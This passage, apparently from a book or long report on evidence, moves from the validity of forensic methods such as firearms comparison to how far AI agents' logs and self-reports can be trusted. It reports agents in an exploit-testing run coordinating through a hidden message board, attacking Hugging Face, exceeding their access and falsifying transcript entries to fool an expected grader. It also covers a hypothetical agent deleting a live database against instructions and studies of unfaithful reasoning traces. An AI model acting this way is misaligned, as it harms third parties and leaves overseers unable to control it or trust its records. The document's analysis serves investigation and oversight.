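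PCAST accepted that an experienced surgeon can judge whether another surgeon acted properly. But someone has to measure how often different guns leave similar marks. Long experience cannot establish that figure, and neither can certificates, professional societies or codes of ethics, which pseudosciences also have. When 15 Australian dental experts examined pictures of six suspected bitemarks, the most experienced tended to disagree most about what had made them.

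A few successful tests don't show that a method is reliable either. PCAST calculated that a method with no errors in ten tests could still have a true error rate of 26%. A method with that error rate would pass all ten tests about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### Hair and fingerprints

Hair examiners made mistakes and also overstated what they knew. In a 2002 study, FBI scientists used DNA to recheck hair comparisons from old cases. Of 80 comparisons in which the laboratory had called the hairs indistinguishable, 9 (11%) involved hairs from different people. That percentage depends partly on how often the police had the right suspect, so a jury could not use it as a measure of how often two people's hairs look alike.

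The FBI and the Justice Department later reviewed examiners' court testimony in a project covering more than 3,000 cases. The first results, from 2015, concerned trials in which hair testimony had counted against the defendant. Examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in more than 95% of those trials, though this is not the share of matches that were wrong. They had almost always claimed more than anyone could support, and neither cross-examination nor judges had stopped them.

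Fingerprint examiners responded to the 2009 report by running proper tests. In an FBI study from 2011, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. The researchers made the task hard by searching a database of 58 million prints for close lookalikes. Examiners declared 6 false matches in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people, or about 1 in 600. In a study by the Miami-Dade police, examiners declared 42 in 995, or about 1 in 24. The Miami researchers suspected that 35 of the 42 were clerical errors, but PCAST counted them because researchers should not remove errors after seeing the results, and because clerical errors can happen in real cases.

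The difference between the two studies' false-match rates is large enough to reverse an investigator's conclusion. The FBI's examiners recognised 92.5% of true matches, which, combined with their false-match rate, gives a likelihood ratio of over 500:1 for a declared match. With Miami's false-match rate and the same recognition rate, the ratio would be about 22:1. If an investigator initially puts the odds at 100:1 against a suspect having left the print, a declared match brings them to about 5:1 in favour on the FBI figures, but leaves them at more than 4:1 against on the Miami figures. Mock jurors in one study guessed that false matches happen once in 5.5 million comparisons, so they would have been overconfident on either set of figures.

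### Guns, and how to count "inconclusive"

Firearms examiners compare tiny marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. Their professional body, the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), lets them declare an identification when the marks are in "sufficient agreement". AFTE defines this as agreement so strong that it is practically impossible for another gun to have made the marks, and leaves the examiner to decide when agreement is that strong. PCAST called the definition circular.

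Examiners could cite many studies with almost no errors. In most of these, examiners matched bullets from a few guns to test shots from the same guns. Every bullet had a match in the set, so an examiner could succeed by choosing the closest one. PCAST pooled four such studies and found 2 false matches in about 10,000 answers. In another study, researchers left out the right gun for 2 of the 15 samples. The false-match rate for those samples was about 2% of conclusive answers, roughly a hundred times the rate in the pooled studies.

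The best study available in 2016 came from the Ames Laboratory, a government laboratory with no connection to the police. Each of 218 examiners made 15 separate comparisons of cartridge cases. In the 2,178 comparisons where the cases came from different guns, examiners correctly eliminated the gun 1,421 times, declared a false match 22 times and answered "inconclusive" 735 times. The error rate depends on what one does with the 735:

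| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| An acceptable answer | 22 of 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5% |
| An error | 757 of 2,178 | 34.8% |

There are arguments for each way of counting inconclusive answers. An examiner who cannot tell should say so, and it seems harsh to call that a mistake. PCAST preferred to leave inconclusive answers out because juries usually hear from examiners who reached a conclusion. It gave the example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. Reporting a 1% error rate would be misleading, since every definite answer was wrong. Critics add that the researchers knew the right answer to every comparison, and that an examiner who knows it is a test can avoid a mistake by answering "inconclusive".

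Likelihood ratios avoid part of this dispute because they don't require anyone to decide whether "inconclusive" is an error. For a declared match, the ratio compares how often examiners declare a match when the gun is the right one with how often they do so when it is not. Each rate is a share of all such comparisons, including the inconclusive ones. But this doesn't help if examiners are more cautious in tests than in real cases.

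An answer of "inconclusive" can also be evidence. In *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, a murder case, Maryland's chief justice described a second Ames Laboratory study, finished in 2020 (Fader, 2023). Examiners answered "inconclusive" for 20.5% of bullets from the same gun and 65.3% of bullets from different guns. The answer was about three times as likely when the guns were different, so it should have helped a defendant. Examiners may have given it more often for different guns partly because some laboratories make it very hard to rule out a gun.

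In the second study, researchers gave examiners comparisons they had already done, without telling them. With bullets from different guns, an examiner chose the same category as before 64.7% of the time, and a second examiner chose the same category as the first only 30.9% of the time. Three of the five categories were grades of "inconclusive", so some of the disagreement was minor. The researchers considered the results good because agreement was higher than they expected, but Fader objected that the agreement they expected was little more than chance would produce.

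### Abruquah v. State

In August 2012, police in Maryland found Ivan Aguirre-Herrera shot dead in the house he shared with Kobina Abruquah. Abruquah told them that he kept two guns in the basement ceiling. At trial, a police firearms examiner testified without qualification that four bullets and a fragment had come from one of those guns, a Taurus revolver. A prisoner also claimed that Abruquah had confessed in jail. A jury convicted Abruquah in 2013. He won an appeal on other grounds, but a second jury convicted him in 2018.

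Before the second trial, the judge held a four-day hearing on the firearms evidence. Maryland still followed the general acceptance test, and the judge found that the method passed. The judge barred any claim of certainty but let the examiner report an "identification". After Maryland adopted the *Daubert* approach in 2020, the judge had to reconsider the question using ten factors. The judge praised the defence's "Herculean effort" to show why the evidence deserved scrutiny, but still admitted the evidence.

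James Hamby, a prosecution witness at the hearing who had worked in the field for nearly 50 years, knew of no real case in which a second examiner had disagreed with the first, and seemed to regard this as a sign of reliability. In the second Ames study, where examiners did not know each other's answers, they disagreed often. A second examiner's agreement is little reassurance if that examiner already knows the first one's answer.

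Maryland's Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 2023 by four votes to three. Fader accepted that the method can reliably show whether marks on a bullet are consistent with a particular gun. But the studies did not show that an examiner can reliably say, without qualification, that the bullet came from that gun. The gap between the data and the opinion was too large, the same fault the US Supreme Court had identified in *Joiner*. The judges could not rule out that the testimony had affected the verdict, so they ordered a new trial.

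The court did not exclude firearms comparison as such. It excluded one conclusion and left the examiner free to offer a weaker one.

Two of the dissenting judges thought that the defence's complaints concerned the weight of the evidence, which was for the jury to decide. The third, Justice Gould, reanalysed the second Ames study and found the results more encouraging. Stuckey (2025) reports in *Abruquah and the Uncertain Future of Forensic Feature-Comparison Evidence* that, even on Gould's figures, examiners disagreed with their own earlier conclusions about 20% of the time and with each other about 30–45% of the time.

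A more practical complaint was that the ruling was vague. *Maryland Supreme Court Resists "Unqualified" Firearms-toolmark Testimony* (2023) notes that the court required a qualification but didn't discuss what it should contain. AFTE asked where an inconclusive answer would fall on a scale from consistent to inconsistent. These objections are fair, because a trial judge has to know what wording a witness may use. Maryland's appeals court partly answered them in August 2025, when it allowed an examiner in *Bryant v. State* to say that bullets and cartridge cases from two shootings were consistent with each other and that a single gun could not be ruled out.

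### What other courts did

*Abruquah* is still the minority position. Firearms evidence became routine after the late 1920s, when the forensic scientist Calvin Goddard popularised the comparison microscope. Stuckey explains that once courts had accepted Goddard's testimony, they admitted later examiners with little inquiry. The 2009 and 2016 reports changed little at first. Capra, the rules committee's reporter, writes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that most courts "have generally not budged from precedent" in response.

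Recent rulings still differ widely. In 2024 a Connecticut judge considered 21 studies published after the PCAST report, found error rates well below 5%, and allowed examiners to testify to a "reasonable degree of certainty". The same year, Maryland's appeals court found 19 new studies unconvincing. None had tested whether examiners repeat their own answers or agree with each other, and the court pointed to false-positive rates above 10%.

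Two Colorado decisions in 2025 favored the prosecution. In *People v. Rodriguez-Ortiz*, the appeals court held that any shortcomings in the firearms evidence affected its weight rather than its admissibility. It distinguished *Abruquah* partly because the Colorado examiner had admitted that the conclusion was subjective, which in the court's view made it a qualified opinion. This is an odd result, because subjectivity is the reason PCAST wanted error rates, and an examiner who admits to it has not told the jury how often examiners are wrong.

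Oregon's appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Adams* in May 2025. It held that the state had not shown that the method was scientifically valid, because examiners do not measure how closely two sets of marks correspond and rely on standards they can't put into words. The judges treated the error-rate studies as neutral, so a method can fail even where the parties dispute its error rate. In July 2025, Maryland's appeals court reversed two more defendants' convictions in *Dunbar v. State*, although their lawyers had never asked for a hearing on the firearms evidence.

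These decisions do not show how often challenges succeed overall, because appeals courts see only some cases and defence lawyers do not challenge every examiner. Nor can a few well-known cases establish the common complaint that judges exclude civil plaintiffs' experts more readily than prosecutors' forensic witnesses. The plaintiff's experts in *Joiner* were excluded because their animal studies provided too little evidence about one man's cancer, while firearms examiners testified for decades without a properly designed study of their error rate, but the civil and criminal experts were answering different questions.

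Capra collected case law for the committee and found that forensic experts had overstated their conclusions in about 25% of reported federal criminal cases. Reported cases are not a random sample of trials, but the figure suggests that the problem extended well beyond hair analysis.

### The replies, and a rule that failed

The Justice Department defended some of the methods. In 2016 it released a document describing hair comparison as "a valid and reliable scientific methodology". As support, it cited a handful of studies from the 1970s and 1980s and the FBI's own 2002 study, in which 11% of the declared matches were wrong. PCAST thought this showed why an agency with no role in prosecutions should evaluate forensic methods.

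Some practitioners also told PCAST that prosecutors could not prove certain cases without bitemark evidence. PCAST replied that the answer was to develop valid methods. The practitioners' worry is understandable, but it assumes that bitemark evidence was identifying the right people.

PCAST was less clear about what judges should do. In its 2016 report, it said that admissibility is for the courts to decide and that it does not give opinions on it. Yet NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, thought PCAST was asking federal judges to refuse evidence from the methods that had failed, against precedent if necessary. In an addendum the following January, PCAST (2017) described the report as addressing when courts should deem forensic testimony admissible.

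Eric Lander, PCAST's co-chair, had also called Capra in 2016 to ask whether the federal rules committee could publish standards for forensic testimony. Capra explained that the committee may write notes only when it changes a rule. Lander asked whether it could "change a comma" and attach a long note. It could not, so Capra drafted a new rule with Lander's help.

The draft would have turned PCAST's two definitions into law. Anyone offering forensic testimony would have had to prove that empirical studies showed the method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate for its intended use. They would also have had to prove that the witness had demonstrated the ability to apply the method, had applied it reliably, and was accurately describing what a match meant. Capra numbered the draft Rule 707, the same number as the committee's later proposal on AI output.

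The committee rejected the draft for three reasons. It overlapped with Rule 702, and members expected judges to fall back on the rule they knew. Nobody had defined "forensic", so it was unclear whether the draft covered arson investigators as well as fingerprint examiners. Members also asked why forensic science should have its own rule when courts admitted questionable experts in other fields too. Capra adds that singling out forensic science would have looked bad given the institutions behind it, the forensic profession and the Justice Department. None of these reasons was that the tests were too strict or that forensic methods could pass them.

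The department preferred to regulate its own witnesses. It wrote standard language that forbids its examiners from claiming a zero error rate or a "reasonable degree of certainty", and it suggested that the committee monitor the results. Capra is sceptical because defendants cannot enforce the policy, a later administration can drop it, and it does not cover the state examiners who often testify in federal cases. The policy also still allows a "source identification", defined as "extremely strong support" for a common source, which sounds like a statistic but is only the examiner's opinion. The attempt to do more produced only the 2023 amendment to Rule 702.

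### Controlling what the examiner sees

Even a valid method can give a wrong result if the examiner knows too much about the case. After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, an FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint from the investigation belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Spanish authorities could not confirm the match, and it was wrong.

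FBI scientists later described how the error happened. The examiner had marked seven points in the blurred print, then looked at Mayfield's clear one and reinterpreted five of the seven to fit. Having found some real similarities, the FBI's examiners began to "find" features that were not there. PCAST calls this confirmation bias, and uses "contextual bias" for the effect of irrelevant information about a case, such as a suspect's confession, on an examiner's judgement.

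The remedy is to control what examiners see and when. They should record what they see in the crime-scene print before they look at any suspect's print, and record later additions separately. They should not learn case facts that are irrelevant to the comparison. Whoever checks the result should not know the first examiner's conclusion. After the Mayfield error, the FBI's laboratory adopted blind checks for its riskiest cases. It also requires examiners to document the crime-scene print first. PCAST found that not all laboratories required this.

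Irrelevant information doesn't always produce errors. In a small experiment from 2009, examiners who received information meant to bias them made no false matches in 69 conclusive comparisons, while the control group made one in 43. The information was designed to put examiners on alert, which may have made them more careful. But an ordered procedure takes little effort, and it records whether an examiner's observations changed.

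The investigator of the deleted database could do the same by first reading the cloud provider's log and the agent's own log and writing down what happened. They could then read the reasoning trace, and only afterwards the statement "I knew I was not allowed to do that". Someone who starts with that statement may read defiance into an ordinary delete command. The summary does not protect against this, because the AI that wrote it had the other four items all at once.

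### How far the comparison holds

The forensic lesson applies most directly to people who interpret agents' words. An engineer who has read a thousand confessions from AI agents is in a similar position to the hair examiner. The engineer cannot know how many were true unless someone independently established what each agent had registered before it acted.

If a company tests confessions only on agents that ignored a prohibition, every confession in the test will be correct, just as every bullet in the older firearms studies had a match. To detect false confessions, the test also needs to include agents that never received the prohibition.

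The firm that developed an agent may hold the records and run the tests, and it also has an interest in the answer because it may face the lawsuit. PCAST wanted people with no stake in the outcome to conduct validation studies. It had reason to worry about studies run by interested parties, because the president of the leading US firm that tests forensic examiners had said publicly, "Easy tests are favored by the community."

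The comparison is weaker for logs, because nobody had to judge whether one thing resembled another when the provider's server recorded a request at 14:07. The server's clock may have been wrong, or entries may be missing, but engineers can test for those faults separately, as scientists do with the steps of a DNA analysis. A black-box study of examiners would not be suitable here. Engineers do use judgement when they draw conclusions that go beyond the log, for example when they infer from the access key that the agent, and nobody else, sent the request.

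Agents are also easier to test than people in one respect, because an investigator with access to the same model and software can rerun a task many times, while nobody can repeat a shooting. This weakens the argument that there is never time for a validation study. But the results may soon be out of date, since a company can replace the model next month and the old model's error rates may not apply to the new one.

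PCAST also said that police may follow leads from exploratory methods during an investigation, but that evidence at trial has to meet a higher standard. By the same reasoning, the agent's confession can prompt an investigator to check whether the instruction to "touch nothing else" ever reached the model.

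## How far can an agent's activity log be trusted?

The camping company's investigator would open the agent's activity log to find out whether the instruction to "touch nothing else" reached the model. Log entries are usually better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own later account. But software can drop entries, clocks can be wrong, and in July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records. The outside investigators tested the records OpenAI gave them and published the results, including the doubts they could not resolve.

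### Who writes the log, and who can change it

The software that carries out a model's tool calls, rather than the model itself, keeps a log if someone has set it up to record each step. In the database case, that software wrote the agent's log, while the cloud provider's servers made the separate entry at 14:07.

An agent that can run commands can often edit files, so it may be able to change or delete entries in a log stored on the machine where it works. If the software sends each entry to another machine, the agent would have to break into that machine to alter the entry there. The agent probably can't alter the provider's log, though an investigator should check what else the agent's access key allowed.

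If an agent can interfere with the software that writes its log, the log can contain false entries even when the stored file is protected. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the agent could access the stored log or whatever produced the entries.

People decide what an agent's log records and how long to keep it. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months but does not prescribe fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or the delegation of work. Six months may be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually. *Beyond Predictable Paths* also warns that an agent's components may run on several machines with inconsistent clocks.

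### Four things to test

"Can we trust this log?" combines four questions, each with its own test.

| Property | Question | Test in the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Is this the record that someone claims it is? | Ask the provider how it produced the file, and match the account and machine identifiers |
| Integrity | Has anyone changed it since the software wrote it? | Compare it with a copy, or a digital fingerprint, that the agent could not reach |
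| Completeness | Does it contain every event that it should? | Pick requests from the provider's log and look for each one in the agent's log |
| Correspondence | Did the event happen as the entry describes it? | Check whether the database disappeared at the time of the delete command |

A log can pass some of these tests and fail others. The provider's log could be authentic and unaltered but lack an entry because a server was overloaded. The agent's log could be complete and still contain a "success" message for a deletion that never took place. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence that a record is authentic, so a court can admit a log before anyone has tested it for gaps.

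### The Hugging Face incident

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add.

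The incident began during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found that they could leave each other notes in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

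The agents' reasoning indicated that they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not running such a check, but the expectation gave the agents a reason to falsify their records, and at least 20% expressed clear interest in doing so. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote only about deceiving the grader, not about deceiving people.

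The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and a set of roughly 1,300 transcripts, each with an agent's actions and reasoning. A message posted by an agent should appear in both, so the investigators could check each source against the other.

### Looking for missing activity

OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete the set was, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They could trace only 3 of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found 6, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and traced 25%. After allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the activity.

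Anyone reading those 285 transcripts would have found plenty of incriminating material and no obvious sign that anything was missing. The gap was noticeable only because a second record existed. OpenAI then ran a simple text search for agents that had used the board and found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

The investigators repeated the test on 100 random messages from the larger set, excluding file transfers. They traced 93 to the exact action that posted them. They linked six more to an agent in the set but could not find the action, and they could not trace the last one at all. Some messages were posted after the agent's transcript broke off. Others came from periods that were lost from the transcript when the agent's computing environment reset to an earlier state.

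Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. A separate estimate that resets caused a loss of 3–4% is consistent with this. However, the sample was small. With 93 successes out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for true coverage runs from about 86% to 97%.

Because the test starts from messages on the board, it would also miss damage caused by an agent that posted nothing. Agents communicated in other places too. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the package store, and both teams found some exchanges outside the store.

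The camping company's investigator would face the same limit. They could find commands missing from the agent's log by sampling requests from the cloud provider's log, but this would not reveal an email that the agent sent through another service.

### Working out when things happened

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times within the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times of the actions in between.

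The method was tested by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours out. These results overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster together, which makes them easier to estimate from one another.

The investigators also checked their estimates against exact times from OpenAI for 20 actions. For the ten where the agent had seen the time, the estimates were right to within seconds. For the other ten, which fell between such moments, they were right to within a few minutes. The sample is small, but the times came from OpenAI's systems, so the check was independent of the transcripts. The investigators still expect some estimates to be hours off where an agent rarely saw the time. In one case, an agent appeared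 to have falsified an entry before the message board existed, and they think the timing or order of the transcript was probably wrong.

Errors of a few minutes don't matter when the question is which day the attack began. But if an engineer had changed the camping agent's instructions at 14:05 and the agent had deleted the database at 14:07, an investigator with only reconstructed times could not tell which came first.

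### Falsified entries

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that an agent had deliberately falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They saw no case of an agent falsifying many entries to achieve some further goal.

The true share of transcripts with any falsification is probably higher than 7%. The investigators used an AI model to search for tampering, and they later came across several cases it had missed, including one by the agent that started the message board. They did not measure how often the model missed such cases.

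The 7% figure is the share of transcripts that contained falsified entries, not the chance that any given log entry is false. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, and the 96 with falsified entries had them only in places. The agents were also unusual. OpenAI had given them hacking tasks, some could run for days, and they shared techniques with hundreds of others. The set left out agents that never used the board. Nobody has shown that office assistants falsify their logs at a similar rate.

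A low overall rate of falsification is less reassuring when an agent has a reason to falsify one particular entry. If the camping agent had falsified one line of its log, it would most likely have been the delete command, which is the line the investigator needs. The provider's log helps because the agent would have had to falsify both records in the same way for them to agree.

Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler tampering in their transcripts, since a sufficiently successful falsification might leave no sign there. They thought this unlikely because they would have expected to find attempts somewhere between the crude tests and a perfect forgery. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on their search being able to detect those intermediate attempts.

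Many agents tried to rewrite old entries. Some edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because a separate mechanism recorded those. The investigators found no successful change to an earlier entry in the transcripts, but could not rule one out.

Agents could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages and never saw one succeed, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board.

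OpenAI's models may not be the only ones that do this. Anthropic has published case studies of misaligned agents and names altering records and mislabelling a transcript among the behaviours developers could learn to measure.

### Letting AI read the records

Three people could not read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the attacking agents.

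The analysis agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries, which the investigators found only on their third visit.

Some errors were matters of judgement. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review it, that agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. The investigators found that the model doing the analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent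 whose transcript it was reading.

They did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They believe a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. They say the investigation would have been impossible in six days without it, which is hard to dispute.

The report's findings therefore deserve different weight. A person can check a transcript to see whether a particular message has a matching action. But the claim that agents only rarely tried to deceive humans depends on how many examples the model overlooked, which nobody measured. Although the underlying log may be sound, that claim resembles a forensic examiner's opinion given without an error rate.

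### OpenAI's account of the same events

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. It covers a longer period, starting in May, and draws on security records that the outside investigators did not have. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate key findings.

The best evidence in this case comes from outside OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after detecting an intruder. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. Because the two companies found the same traces in separate records, it is difficult to see how an agent could have produced this match by editing a transcript.

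The two reports seem to conflict on tampering. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use some other log, but neither team explains the discrepancy. Wijk and colleagues guess that a grader looking for cheating would have read transcripts like theirs, which makes that explanation less likely. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. Until someone establishes which log OpenAI meant, its assurance should carry little weight as evidence that the transcripts are intact.

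The reports differ on smaller points as well. OpenAI counts 14 Hugging Face credentials that an agent found on 10 July, while the outside investigators mention two working ones. They may have been counting different things.

The two teams also differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, because they could already generate the answers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the investigators as saying that nearly all the agents' effort went into making their answers look legitimate. Both teams agree on what happened to Hugging Face's servers, but a list of commands cannot settle the question of motive. The answer depends on how far one trusts the agents' written reasoning.

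Forlini also points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions made clear that agents should use only the intended flaw. Readers cannot check this without the wording, just as they could not if the camping company described its instruction but did not produce it.

### Records that nobody read in time

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and gaining internet access that it should not have had. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how significant the agents'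 communication was. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after the attack peaked.

The delay weakened the evidence. If OpenAI had copied the message board on 13 July, agents would have had less opportunity to tamper with it, and the investigators would have less doubt about deleted messages.

Anthropic also reviewed more than 141,000 records of earlier cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

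A company may learn nothing from an excellent log if nobody reads it for weeks. In that time, memories fade, staff replace the model and other companies may delete their own logs, so an investigator loses evidence that could have confirmed or contradicted the log.

The obvious remedy is to read logs automatically. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent tests. In tests that used its standard isolation tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems, though models had exploited configuration mistakes. How reassuring this is depends on how many escapes the monitors would miss, and the search at OpenAI for falsified entries missed several.

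### Comparing the agent's account with an independent one

The investigators at OpenAI had to improvise their checks after the event. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes building one in from the start. The agent would fill in an Agent Execution Record as it works, stating at each step what it intends to do, which tools it called, what it observed and what it concluded.

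Separate software records the agent's tool calls, commands and file changes in a place the agent can read but not modify. After the run, another program compares this record with the agent's own account. It checks for calls that the agent omitted or invented, and for calls where the tool or its inputs differ. In the paper's example, an agent reports searching in Montreal when the request it sent was for Ashburn.

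The program then produces a "fidelity score" between 0 and 1. A high score means the agent's account of its actions closely matches the independent one. The score breaks down into parts, such as the shares of hidden and fabricated calls.

An overall accuracy score can hide the error that matters most to an investigation. Suppose the camping agent made 200 tool calls and reported all of them correctly except the deletion, which it omitted. Its record would cover 99.5% of its calls but lack the one that investigators need. A second agent might score worse because it misspelled a tool's name fifty times. For a finding about the deletion, the investigator should examine the mismatched entries and treat the overall score as a guide to the record's general accuracy.

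The score also can't show why an agent acted. Vispute and Kadam describe two runs in which an agent investigating a database failure makes the same check, with identical tool calls. In one run it is working through a list of possible causes, and in the other it has recognised a clue in an error message. Similarly, an agent that mistook the live database for a test copy could send the same delete command as one that knew the difference. Vispute and Kadam accept that the reasons in the record remain the agent's own account.

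The design is still a proposal, and the paper contains a plan for measuring fidelity but no measured scores. According to the paper, the agent cannot switch off the recording of commands, but no test is reported in which an agent tried. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of the containers meant to confine them, so this claim needs testing. A recorder on the same machine may be independent of the agent's account but still vulnerable to tampering by the agent. The cloud provider's log is better protected because a different company runs it on different computers.

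### What a cryptographic seal proves

A company can also seal its logs so that later changes can be detected. It usually does this with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. The company stores the hash where the agent, and ideally the company itself, cannot alter it. An investigator later recalculates the hash from the log and compares it with the stored one.

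*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes storing such hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite. A trusted timestamping service could serve the same purpose. Only the hash leaves the company, so the log can stay confidential. If the log's hash later matches the recorded one, nobody has changed the log since the hash was recorded.

Like the signatures that Zhao discusses, a seal can't show that the log is complete. It doesn't prove that the log is true either. Brömme notes that a compromised system could suppress the real communication and seal a harmless substitute. Numbering the entries and including each one's hash in the next would expose a later deletion from the middle of the sequence.

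A seal can reveal only changes made after it is applied, so if the camping company sealed its logs on the hour, someone could change the 14:07 entry until 15:00 and the seal would not show it. The seals may also be in a different order from the events, because several agents can submit hashes at once and the ledger may process them out of order.

A broken seal also needs investigation. Two programs can save the same entry with different spacing or date formats, which produces different hashes even without tampering. Brömme therefore wants companies to set a standard format before they start sealing.

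At OpenAI, seals on the message board could have shown whether agents had deleted or edited messages before 20 July, if OpenAI had stored the hashes beyond the agents' reach. Seals would not have exposed the falsified entries in the transcripts, because those entries were already false when the software recorded them and their hashes would have matched. To catch such entries, an investigator needs a second record of the same event, made by something the agent did not control.

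## How far can a model's account of its own conduct be trusted?

The cloud provider's log can show that the camping company's agent deleted the live database, but not whether the agent had taken in the instruction to "touch nothing else". Only the model's own words address that question directly, and the reasoning it wrote during the task contradicts the confession it gave that evening.

Researchers have tested three kinds of self-report: the reasoning a model writes during a task, the explanations it gives afterwards, and admissions elicited through special training or by examining the model's internal activity. In these tests, self-reports were fairly reliable about what a model did, especially if it did something complicated, but much less reliable about what it knew or why it acted.

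### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a reasoning trace omits something that influenced a model by supplying the influence themselves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical test. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer. They then repeat the question with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is picked at random from the answers the model did not give. If the model switches to C, the line probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the line.

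Anthropic ran a study of this kind in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out their reasoning. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the models acknowledged some types of hint as rarely as 25% of the time.

At that rate, an investigator learns little from what a trace leaves out. Suppose a trace mentions an influence 25% of the time when the influence was at work, and never when it was not. The trace then omits it 75% of the time in the first case and always in the second, a likelihood ratio of 3:4. An investigator who began at even odds would lower the probability that the influence was at work only to 43%. So if the camping agent's trace never mentions the prohibition, that is weak evidence that the agent had overlooked it.

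Other models and hints give quite different figures. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that, with the Stanford professor hint, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% and the ordinary model Qwen 2.5 72B scored 43.9%. Researchers have also cut traces short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. An investigator therefore can't apply a rate measured on quiz questions to an incident such as a deleted database.

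Which text the investigator has also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports a keyword search that found acknowledgements of the hint in 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. An investigator who had only the final answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements.

Some researchers doubt that hint tests measure faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a keyword search can mislead because a model may mention a hint that had no effect on it. Anthropic has also reported that Claude Opus 4 uses such hints much less often than earlier models, which leaves fewer answers changed by a hint to study. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, an online post, argues that this has not made the tests useless.

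### When a task needs written reasoning

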